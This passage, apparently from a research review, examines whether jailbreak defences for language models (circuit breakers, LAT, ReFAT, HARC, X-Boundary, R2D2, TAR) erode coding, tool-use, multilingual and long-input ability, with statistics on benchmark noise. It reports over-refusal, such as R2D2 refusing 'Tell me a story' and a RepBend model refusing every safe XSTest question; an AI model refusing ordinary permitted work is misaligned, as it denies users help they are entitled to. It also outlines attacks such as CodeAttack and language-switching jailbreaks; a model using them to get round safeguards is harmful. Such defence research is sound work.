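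The style explanation applies more directly to several of the other defences. CAT, MixAT and ReFAT all fine-tune on ready-made harmless answers. If those answers have no chain of thought, a reasoning model might learn to stop thinking before it answers. LAT with a KL penalty avoids this problem on harmless prompts but still trains towards short refusals that Llama-2 wrote. Adversarial self-distillation uses the model's own text for both harmless and harmful prompts, so it should do best if the style explanation is right. I have only moderate confidence in these predictions.

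### No tests of LAT, ReFAT or DAT on long reasoning

A search found no test of LAT, ReFAT or DAT on a reasoning model with hard problems such as AIME or GPQA. Muhamed and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length, with ReFAT, but they measured its abilities on MMLU and MT-Bench. For circuit breakers, the search found only the GSM8K and MATH-500 results of Li and colleagues. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) also note in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that circuit breakers have had "limited evaluation on reasoning models".

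Shah and colleagues' own method is a form of adversarial training built for reasoning models. It trains the model so that its activations on a jailbreak version of a harmful request match the original model's activations on the plain request. It does this only at about the last six tokens before the model starts to think, so it puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models to respond to the jailbreak with the original model's full response to the plain request, including its reasoning.

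They tested both methods on five reasoning models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-20B. After jailbreak training, MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the originals, with the activation method a few points behind the other. That is mildly encouraging, but MMLU questions need little long reasoning, so a model could lose much of its skill at competition mathematics without a visible change in its MMLU score. In a related experiment on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is given to work on), fine-tuning on whole responses greatly reduced Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks. Settings that preserved accuracy gave a weaker defence.

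In *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the Llama-based R1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of thought whose activations lie near those of safe reasoning. They report much safer reasoning and answers, and an 8.0% improvement in performance over the base models. A small loss would fit the style explanation, since the models learn from responses they generate themselves. An improvement is harder to explain, because all three parts of the reward concern safety rather than correct solutions.

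## Coding, tool use, other languages and long inputs

UltraChat, the usual retain set, contains little that resembles coding, tool use, conversation in other languages or work on long documents, so these tasks are good tests for lost ability. Few researchers have used them. Several teams have measured coding after representation rerouting (RR), and one has measured tool use. The papers that introduced LAT, ReFAT and the defences based on input embeddings report no separate score for any of these four tasks.

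### Coding

Most of the coding evidence comes from HumanEval, which runs a model's code against test cases. Lu and colleagues used it to test four chat models trained with RR, plain refusal training or their own method, X-Boundary. Their retain data were mainly chat conversations and refusals, so HumanEval is nearly off-distribution for these models.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, ran it after RR and after a newer method. HARC starts from evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it as two separate directions in its activations, and that many jailbreaks suppress one or both. Training teaches the model to activate the two together. For a harmful request, it minimises

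$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. A corresponding loss pushes both cosines down to zero on harmless requests. HARC applies the same idea to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer and adds a KL penalty on UltraChat with ten times the weight of the other terms.

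The table shows HumanEval scores in percent, and each problem is worth 0.6 points. The last column is X-Boundary for the first four rows and HARC for the rest.

| Model | Tested by | Original | Refusal training | RR | X-Boundary or HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Lu and colleagues | 59.2 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Lu and colleagues | 34.8 | 27.4 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lu and colleagues | 81.7 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
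| Qwen2.5-14B | Lu and colleagues | 79.9 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chua and colleagues | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chua and colleagues | 64.0 | 59.1 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chua and colleagues | 79.3 | | | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chua and colleagues | 64.6 | | | 62.8 |

RR lowered the score by at most two problems out of 164 on any model, and raised it by five on Qwen2.5-14B. Plain refusal training lowered the score by 3 to 12 problems on five of the six models. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning on ready-made answers does more harm than the adversarial part of the training.

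Changes of one or two problems on this test are too small to distinguish from chance. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which tested code generation by models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, reports that single runs of four setups scored 5 to 8 problems above the average of five runs. The gains for HARC on Qwen2.5-7B and for RR on Qwen2.5-14B could therefore also be chance.

The two teams also got different scores for the original Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 134 problems in the tests by Lu and colleagues and 105 in those by Chua and colleagues. That gap is larger than the effect of any defence in the table. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen solved only one more problem than the 7-billion-parameter one. It should have done much better, so something other than programming skill seems to limit these scores, perhaps the way the scoring program extracts code from a reply,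 and this could also hide a real loss of programming skill.

One of their baselines gives a stronger reason to doubt HumanEval, because it shows that a model can keep its score and still be useless as a programming assistant. Chua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their own version of RepBend, and the resulting model refused every safe question in XSTest. It satisfied 0.4% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit constraints such as a word count, and its MT-Bench score was equivalent to 1 out of 10. Yet it scored 64.6% on HumanEval, slightly above the original model. The models that Yousefpour and colleagues trained with RepBend answered most harmless requests, so this failure probably comes from the new version and not from the method. Developers often run HumanEval by giving the model the first lines of a function to continue, without the chat template.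 If Chua and colleagues did so, the test may have bypassed the refusals, as Xhonneux and colleagues warned about MMLU.

Lu and colleagues also tested two distillations of DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder problems from programming contests. RR barely changed the scores (40.0% to 40.7% on the Llama version, 39.8% to 39.3% on the Qwen version), but it also barely made the models safer, cutting the share of harmful HarmBench requests they answered by less than 3 points. The X-Boundary results are more informative because that method cut the share from 55.4% to 13.3% on the Llama version and from 60.4% to 20.8% on the Qwen version, while neither coding score moved by more than 0.3 points. This is the best evidence so far that a small reasoning model can become much more robust and still program as well as before. It is somewhat at odds with the drop in arithmetic performance that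 Li and colleagues found after RR on other reasoning models, though X-Boundary uses a different retain set and an extra loss term.

Coding ability may survive partly because the training has little effect on how models handle coding prompts. Chua and colleagues tested their models with CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a code-completion task. On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced the average harm score of replies (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.655 to 0.010 for a persuasion attack, but only from 0.350 to 0.290 for CodeAttack. They found that the model's activations on CodeAttack prompts look much like those on harmless prompts, which leaves HARC's loss with little to act on. A second round of training, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, reduced the CodeAttack score to 0.060, and HumanEval accuracy fell to 59.8%, four problems below the original model. Four problems can't establish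 a trade-off, but one would expect any trade-off to appear in defences that work against CodeAttack.

A different kind of safety training, which uses reinforcement learning, also seems to leave coding ability intact. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), scores on MBPP (another set of short Python problems) rose for every model, and HumanEval scores stayed about the same.

Searches found no coding benchmark scores for LAT or ReFAT models. None of the papers discussed here tests a defended model on SWE-bench, which involves fixing real bugs in large projects, and none counts refusals of harmless security work, such as checking one's own login page for weaknesses. The missing refusal counts matter because the harmful examples for RR include cybercrime, and the released Llama-3 model already refuses many harmless requests that contain alarming words.

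### Tool use

Zou and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B with RR to resist misuse as an agent. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, the RR model scored 76.0, against 74.8 for the original. Adding a safety prompt to the original model lowered its score to 72.0. On 100 harmful requests that required a function call, RR training reduced compliance from 58% to 8%, and from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the reply to begin with a function's name.

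The retain set for this version included function-calling examples, so this was not an off-distribution test. The examples came from Glaive Function Calling v2, a public set of function-calling conversations, which also supplied the function definitions for the harmful examples. Zou and colleagues give no function-calling score for the ordinary circuit-breaker model, whose retain set had no such examples, so it's unknown whether the model would have kept the ability without them. The 1.2-point gain is probably chance, since the retain term doesn't train the model to make better calls.

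They also didn't measure how often the agent refuses harmless calls. One of their harmful requests is to email a woman to tell her she has won a $10 million lottery, and an agent that has learned to refuse this might also refuse to notify the winner of a real lottery.

IFEval gives some indirect evidence about tool use, because it tests whether a model follows instructions, including those on format, and a tool call in the wrong format is useless. Chua and colleagues found that RR lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint from 52.1% to 49.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.6% to 51.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. These drops are 16 and 13 prompts out of 541, and either could be chance.

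Plain refusal training, which fine-tuned the model on UltraChat's answers as well as on refusals, lowered Qwen's IFEval score much further, to 33.1%. When Chua and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning on UltraChat with a KL penalty on the same data, the score recovered to 51.2%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.7 to 8.3, slightly above the original model's 8.2. On Llama, the same change raised IFEval from 45.7% to 50.0%. This is the cleanest evidence that a KL penalty protects writing and instruction-following, because earlier comparisons of the two retain terms mixed in other differences. However, the models with the penalty were also somewhat easier to attack. The absolute scores may be unreliable, since GPT-4o judged the answers and an appendix gives 69% for an original model that scores 52% or 54% in the main results.

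### Other languages

Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages with Google Translate, gave them to the models, and translated the replies back into English for grading. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Language | Llama-3-8B before | after RR | Mistral-7B before | after RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 24.8 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 7.4 |
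| Italian | 26.6 | 3.7 | 50.7 | 6.6 |
| Ukrainian | 21.1 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 9.1 |
| Thai | 22.4 | 2.9 | 31.2 | 12.8 |
| Zulu | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Guarani | 16.2 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |

These results measure safety and provide almost no evidence about ability. Before any robustness training, Llama-3 answered 26.6% of the harmful requests in Italian but only 4.6% in Zulu. The Zulu rate was probably lower because the model often misunderstood the request or could not write a usable answer, not because its developers made it safest in Zulu. An attack succeeds only if the model understands the request and writes a reply that is coherent and harmful and remains so after translation back into English, so a clear refusal and nonsense both count as failures.

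RR makes lost language ability and learned refusal even harder to tell apart, because it trains a model to break off harmful answers into incoherent text. If RR had destroyed a model's ability to use Guarani, its attack success rate in Guarani would fall, just as it would if the model had learned to recognise and refuse harmful requests in the language. Harmless questions in Guarani would separate the two cases, since only the damaged model would fail them, but Zou and colleagues didn't ask any.

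There is less evidence on ReFAT. Yu and colleagues give no attack success rates by language, but they show an attack that got a ReFAT model to reply in Italian with code for bypassing a website's input checks. They say the defence is weaker when an attack pushes the model into another language or very colloquial English, and suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied requests. The effect on ability is unclear. A defence that barely works in Italian may also do little damage to the model's Italian, but if it does cause damage, the retain set contains little Italian to limit it.

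A search found no scores for defended models on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, or on any multilingual version of MMLU.

### Long inputs

None of the papers discussed here tests a defended model on LongBench or RULER, the usual benchmarks for long inputs. One reason may be that Llama-3-8B, which most of them use, accepts only 8,192 tokens.

The training texts are short as well. Yu and colleagues cut theirs to 512 tokens, while Chua and colleagues allowed 2,048 when they retrained RR and 512 for RepBend. Zou and colleagues say their work focuses on single-turn conversations. Lu and colleagues trained and attacked models with multi-turn conversations, but tested ability and over-refusal with single requests. MT-Bench has only two turns.

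The closest thing to a long-context test is the long output of reasoning models, which have to keep track of their own earlier text. Lu and colleagues found that the R1 distillations wrote about 6,500 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem both before and after the defences, and their coding scores held. On competition mathematics, the Llama version's average output fell from 15,700 tokens to 13,300 after X-Boundary, but it solved as many problems as before. Lu and colleagues warn that shorter outputs may indirectly harm reasoning, though the Qwen version's outputs on the same problems grew from 11,000 to 13,000 tokens.

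A defence could still misfire late in a long input, although this is a conjecture that none of these papers tests. The simplest version concerns the number of opportunities. If each token of harmless text has a small chance $q$ of setting off the trained response by mistake, and these chances are independent, then the probability that it happens at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in 100,000, this is 0.5% for a 500-token exchange and 63% for a 100,000-token document. Tests on short prompts would almost never reveal the problem. Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, though, and should cluster in passages that resemble harmful text, so the risk might be higher for a murder trial transcript than for a cookery book of the same length.

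A result from Zou and colleagues makes the clustered version more plausible. They wrote the opening of a recipe for methamphetamine into the model's reply and recorded the activations as the model processed it. From layer 10 onwards, the activations turned sharply away from the original model's before the model had generated a word. Processing harmful text can therefore be enough to trigger the circuit breaker. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a long case file that includes such a recipe might get a refusal or gibberish, even though the request is harmless. However, a few dangerous sentences among thousands of ordinary ones might have little effect on the activations at the point where the model begins to answer. The steady scores on long reasoning are also evidence against a general drift with length, but those texts contained mathematics, science and code, and probably nothing that sounds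 harmful.

### An adequate experiment for each kind of task

All four experiments need the same basic comparison. Researchers would train the same original model in three ways: with plain refusal training, with the defence, and with the defence plus retain data that match the task. Each version would need at least three training runs. Researchers would also need to check that the defence made the model harder to attack, because several of the reassuring results above come from models that the defence hardly changed. Graders should record every answer as correct, wrong, refused or incoherent. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters would both be feasible, since Chua and colleagues trained HARC on the larger size with two GPUs.

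Coding tests should compare RR, LAT and ReFAT. About 1,000 contest problems published after the original model's training would be enough, with five attempts at each and the chat template in place. The larger model should also attempt 500 bug fixes in real projects, because an 8-billion-parameter model would solve too few of them to reveal a decline. Another 500 tasks should be harmless security work with automatic tests, such as fixing a database query that lets attackers in.

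The tool-use experiment can stay close to Zou and colleagues' method. It would train Llama-3.1-8B with RR twice, with and without the Glaive examples, and test both versions on 2,000 single function calls and 500 tasks where each call depends on the previous result. If the version trained without Glaive scored as well, transfer from chat data would be enough to preserve tool-use ability. The experiment should also include 500 harmless requests that use the same functions as harmful ones.

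Tests in other languages need a model that already handles many of them well, such as Qwen3-8B. *AdaMame* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, groups the languages of two arithmetic benchmarks by how much text and how many speakers they have. French, English, Spanish and Chinese are in the top group, and Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are in the bottom one. With 250 problems per language, each group would have 1,000. Graders would need to record the language of the reasoning, because undefended models often switch to another one. Each language should also have 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on similar subjects, with fluent speakers grading the replies. A drop in harmful answers would count as a safety gain only in languages where the replies to harmless requests stayed good.

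Llama-3.1-8B would suit a test of long inputs because it accepts about 128,000 tokens. Researchers could hide the facts needed for 500 questions in documents of 1,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 100,000 tokens, and write each document in two versions. One would contain only neutral text, and the other would include a page of court testimony or news reporting about a crime. They would then measure the gap in accuracy between the original and defended models at each length. If the gap widened with length in both versions, the training would have weakened long-context processing in general. If it widened only in the documents with the crime page, the cause would be the defence's reaction to that content.

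## Can standard benchmarks detect the loss?

The experiments proposed above use hundreds or thousands of questions because random variation in a short test can easily hide a small loss of ability. Most published claims rest on existing benchmarks, so we need to know how small a loss each benchmark can detect, which abilities it covers, and how it scores answers in an unexpected form.

### The noise in a single score

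A model that solves 80% of GSM8K would solve a slightly different share of another 1,319 school arithmetic problems, even though its ability would be the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The typical error this causes in the average is the standard error:

$$SE=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad\text{or for answers that are simply right or wrong,}\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

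Here $n$ is the number of questions, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, and $p$ is the share of correct answers. The measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score on the whole pool about 95% of the time.

The standard error is 1.1 points for a GSM8K score of 80% and 0.4 points for an MMLU score of 65% on 14,079 questions. The gap between two models has a larger error because both scores are uncertain. If we treat the scores as independent, their errors combine as $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$, which gives about 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MMLU. Two equally able models would then differ by 2 points or more on GSM8K about one time in five. Similarly, *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

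MT-Bench has 80 questions, each scored out of 10. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, which is a guess (it cannot exceed 3.7 when the average is 8), the standard error would be 0.22, and a gap of up to 0.6 between two models, or 6 points out of 100, could easily be chance. The drops of 15 to 23 points out of 100 after MixAT training on three of its four models are much larger than that, but most of the gaps between ReFAT, CAT and LAT are not.

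A model that misunderstands the first part of an MT-Bench question will probably do badly on the second part too, so the 160 replies contain less information than 160 separate questions would. Miller gives a correction for related questions and applies it to MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each translated into ten languages. The correction raised one model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Tests of a defended model on translated problems would probably show a similar increase.

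### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose a defence lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of cases and catch a real fall in 80% of cases. The fall $\delta$ then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so the number of questions needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. If the two runs are independent, $V$ is the sum of the two variances, $0.8\times0.2+0.78\times0.22=0.33$, and $n$ is about 6,500 questions per model. The common shortcut of using the variance at 80% for both models gives 6,300. GSM8K has about a fifth as many.

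But researchers usually give both models the same questions. A paired comparison looks at each question in turn, and the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong add almost nothing to the noise. If a share $f$ of the answers flips between right and wrong, then

$$V=f-\delta^2$$

Suppose 6% of answers flip, 4% from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Then $V$ is 0.0596 and the test needs only about 1,200 questions. The same formula covers two independent models, which would disagree on about 33% of the questions if they had these scores.

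The table shows the results of both calculations for tests used in this literature. The last two columns give the smallest drop, in points, that each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Test | Questions | Assumed score (%) | Standard error | Independent scores | Paired, 6% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 65 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, 100 questions per subject | 5,700 | 65 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
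| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, small subset | 560 | 45 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 60 | 3.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

Many of the reported MMLU losses, at roughly 0.6 to 1.5 points, lie between the last two columns. Researchers could detect them by pairing the two models' answers to each question, but not by comparing averages. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error whenever a paper compares models. The main papers on RR, LAT, ReFAT and CAT give only averages, so readers can't make the paired comparison.

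The 6% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for short questions. When Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on medical questions, 7.2% of its answers to unrelated questions flipped. More answers probably flip when a model writes out its solution and chooses words partly at random, because it then sometimes gives different answers to the same question. If 15% flipped, the test would need about 2,900 questions.

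Asking each question several times reduces this second kind of noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest detectable drop was 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Several of the GPQA losses from safety training were smaller than 13 points, so they are less certain than they appear in the tables.

### Errors that more questions don't remove

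A larger benchmark does not reduce variation between training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues found a standard error of 0.9 points on MMLU over three LAT runs on Llama-3, which implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. That is four times the sampling error of the full test. A paired comparison of one defended model with the original can show that this model lost ability, but a developer who repeats the training may get a better or worse model.

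Testing on many benchmarks also makes false positives more likely. If a defence changes nothing and researchers make 12 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A stricter threshold of about 2.9 standard errors corrects for this, and the drops in HellaSwag scores after RR are still significant at that threshold. A re-analysis in *evalci* found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in a public comparison of many models were no longer significant after a correction of this kind.

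Published error bars may also be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and a score drop of three reported standard errors could be due to chance.

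### R2D2 scored higher on MMLU and lower on arithmetic

A precise test can still miss a loss if it measures the wrong ability. Zou and colleagues ran the six leaderboard tests on R2D2, the defence trained on optimised attack text, and compared it with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2.

| Test | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | R2D2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 | 61.3 | +2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.3 | 60.9 | −1.4 |
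| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 83.0 | −1.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 45.5 | −21.3 |
| WinoGrande | 76.8 | 78.6 | +1.8 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 38.1 | −4.8 |
| Leaderboard average | 65.4 | 61.2 | −4.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | −1.60 |

Anyone looking only at MMLU would conclude that R2D2 improved the model. The MMLU gain is almost four standard errors, so it isn't chance, and the GSM8K difference is about two and a half standard errors. The leaderboard average shows a loss, but almost all of it comes from TruthfulQA. Without that test, the two models' averages would differ by only 0.8 points.

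However, the table doesn't show what R2D2 did to a model, because the two models were trained differently. According to *HarmBench* (2024), R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral-7B, which had no chat training, and was fine-tuned for 500 steps on UltraChat and the adversarial examples together. Mistral AI trained the Instruct model on its own data. R2D2 was never an ordinary chat model, so there is no chat-model score from before its adversarial training.

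The TruthfulQA gap could come from differences in chat training. Fine-tuning can change that score considerably, as Cygnet's 8.3-point gain suggests. Mistral AI may have taught the Instruct model to avoid common misconceptions, while R2D2 never learned to and so had no such ability to lose. The GSM8K gap could have a similar cause, since UltraChat contains little mathematics.

The size of the MT-Bench loss also depends on which baseline score we use. *HarmBench* reports 6.5 for the Instruct model and 6.0 for R2D2, and concludes that adversarial training can preserve general performance. Zou and colleagues measured 7.60 for the same Instruct model, which makes the gap about three times as large.

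Xhonneux and colleagues also compared R2D2 with Zephyr-7B, a closer baseline because it too started from base Mistral and was trained on UltraChat. The pattern was similar. R2D2 scored higher on MMLU (61.7 against 60.3) but lower on ARC-Challenge (48.1 against 52.5) and MT-Bench (5.74 against 7.28). Unlike R2D2, Zephyr was then trained on preferred and rejected answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence either. The right control would be base Mistral trained for the same 500 steps on UltraChat without adversarial examples.

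The over-refusal is much harder to attribute to chat training. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the 40 simple requests in the Harmless set, while Zephyr answered all of them. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. They suggest this is why the model can look useful even on MT-Bench, which does use the chat template. A benchmark with few blunt commands would hardly reveal the problem, even if it had many questions.

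### Rewriting MMLU as a user would ask it

Standard MMLU prompts name the subject and show several solved questions before the real one, which few users would do. Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, built USEBench, a benchmark that omits both. They took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 570 in all, and asked the model to analyse every option and then answer in a set format. They count an answer in any other format as wrong because it may be useless to a user or an automated process.

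They applied seven defences to various models. PPL blocks prompts whose text looks improbable. S-LM randomly changes characters in the prompt. SR, PAT and ICD add safety text to the prompt, and ICD's text consists of examples of refusals. Only CST and SafeUnlearn change the model's weights. CST fine-tunes the model on synthetic safety preferences, and SafeUnlearn makes it unlearn harmful knowledge. The seven defences do not include RR, LAT or ReFAT.

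The table gives some of the results. The refusal columns cover 500 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless or debatable.

| Model and defence | Accuracy before (%) | after | Refusals before (%) | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PAT | 31 | 2 | 46 | 47 |
| Llama-2-7B, ICD | 31 | 3 | 46 | 91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAT | 65 | 46 | 8 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, SafeUnlearn | 18 | 50 | 7 | 42 |
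| Vicuna-7B, SafeUnlearn | 48 | 49 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B, CST | 66 | 62 | 19 | 95 |

Mai and colleagues report that utility fell by up to 29%. That figure is the drop in percentage points for Llama-2 with PAT, which lost more than nine tenths of its score and ended at 2%. PAT only adds text to the prompt, so it did not remove any knowledge from the model's weights. Guessing would score 25%, so the model was mostly not giving usable answers. Mai and colleagues also found that with ICD, Llama-2 refused harmless prompts because it was responding to the harmful example in the defence's own text. We cannot learn from either result what happens when training changes a model's weights.

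Mistral's accuracy rose by 32 points after fine-tuning with SafeUnlearn. When Mai and colleagues read the answers, they found that the fine-tuned model had simply become better at following the requested format. The original model scored 18% on this version of MMLU, but it scores about 59% on the usual version. A gain this large from better formatting could hide a loss of knowledge.

CST and SafeUnlearn are the closest of the seven to the defences in the earlier sections, and they hardly lowered accuracy. Llama-3 lost 4 points with CST, which could be chance on 570 questions, but its refusal rate on the harmless or debatable prompts rose from 19% to 95%. Making exam questions look more like real use therefore did little to expose over-refusal, presumably because the questions still didn't sound dangerous.

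### The collapse on MMLU-Pro

Other defences aim to stop someone who has a model's weights from fine-tuning it to be harmful. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, measuring ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. The defences CTRL and T-Vaccine each lowered the scores of two Llama-3-8B models from about 40% to about 8%, slightly below what guessing would give.

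The CTRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeated an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the question. Without the examples, it wrote wrong answers or nonsense, such as one word over and over, and still scored 8%. Plain fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without CTRL's method of selecting and rewriting it, did just as badly, so the data or the training settings were probably to blame, much as in the earlier cases where ordinary refusal training did more harm than attacks.

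Hossain and colleagues separated formatting errors from lost ability most carefully for a third method, TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it. The version that TAR's developers released scored 18%, against about 45% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In 22% of its replies, it gave the text of an option without the letter that the scoring program required. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose to 24%. Bad formatting therefore explains about 6 of the 27 lost points (the figure in the paper's main text is 8), and wrong answers explain the rest.

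TAR's developers had reported a drop on ordinary MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%, so the older benchmark also detected the damage. Regrading made no meaningful difference for most other models in the study, and the two graders agreed on 98.4% of answers. Format errors can cause much of a loss, but they seem to be concentrated in a few badly affected models.

The loss also depends on a defence's settings. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences on three models, choosing the settings that best resisted a weak attack. In five of the six cases, the tuned version lost less ability than the default one. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 14 points with one defence's default settings and 8 after tuning.

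### When a steady score is good evidence

Standard benchmarks can detect serious damage to an 8-billion-parameter model. On MMLU-Pro, for example, scores collapsed for TAR, CTRL and T-Vaccine. Hossain and colleagues also tested the released RR, LAT and ReFAT versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with CRL, a method that extends circuit breaking. All four scored at least 40% on MMLU-Pro. Its questions are harder than MMLU's, and the developers do not mention using them for training or tuning. This is good evidence that RR, LAT and ReFAT did not cause damage on the scale seen with TAR, CTRL and T-Vaccine.

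A standard benchmark can miss a small loss. With 560 questions, the margin of error on the gap between two independent scores is almost 6 points, so a fall from 45% to 40% is within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a way to make claims of no loss precise. Researchers fix in advance the largest loss they would accept, then check that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. They also include a model with a known defect to confirm that the test can detect one.

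By this standard, Llama-3's steady GSM8K score after RR supports the claim that the model lost no more than about 3 points, but not that it lost no more than 2. If only 6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, a paired comparison would shrink the margin to about 1.3 points and support both claims. Zou and colleagues could have made this comparison without further training by counting the answers that flipped.

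A steady score on one test may also be evidence of steady performance on others. Hossain and colleagues found that when fine-tuning attacks lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. They use this to justify testing on MMLU-Pro alone. But the finding concerns cases where MMLU-Pro fell, and robustness training may leave that score steady while lowering others. In several of the results for ReFAT and MixAT, MMLU scores barely changed while MT-Bench scores fell sharply. A steady score on a knowledge test is therefore good evidence that a model kept its knowledge, but weaker evidence that it kept its writing ability or its skill at long tasks.

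### Scores for frontier models

None of the papers discussed here gives capability scores before and after robustness training for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The largest models with such scores are the 70- and 72-billion-parameter ones that Chua and colleagues trained with HARC. Hossain and colleagues used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters in some of their experiments, but only to test attacks on undefended models.

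Mai and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was near the frontier in 2024. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 80–82% with the three defences that add safety text. The researchers suggest that the extra text led it to reason at greater length. This is weak evidence about robustness training, because the defences didn't change the model's weights.

Outsiders can't easily run the missing comparison. Only the developer has the weights from before the robustness training, and two released versions of a model usually differ in many other ways, as R2D2 and Mistral-Instruct do. The developer would have to train a second copy in the same way but without the robustness examples. This could take little compute if the robustness training comes last and is as short as RR's 150 steps, but a lot if the developer mixes it into months of other training.

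A frontier model would also need harder tests than GSM8K. Suppose a task takes $k$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $s$, independently, so it completes the task with probability $s^k$. If a defence lowers $s$ from 99.9% to 99.8%, success on a five-step problem falls from 99.5% to 99.0%, which would be easy to miss on GSM8K. On a 500-step task it falls from 61% to 37%. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Two of the reasoning models that Li and colleagues trained with circuit breakers also don't fit it, because they lost more on GSM8K than on harder mathematics. But a developer who wants to show that a defence left a model's abilities intact should include some tasks that the original model completes only about half the time.
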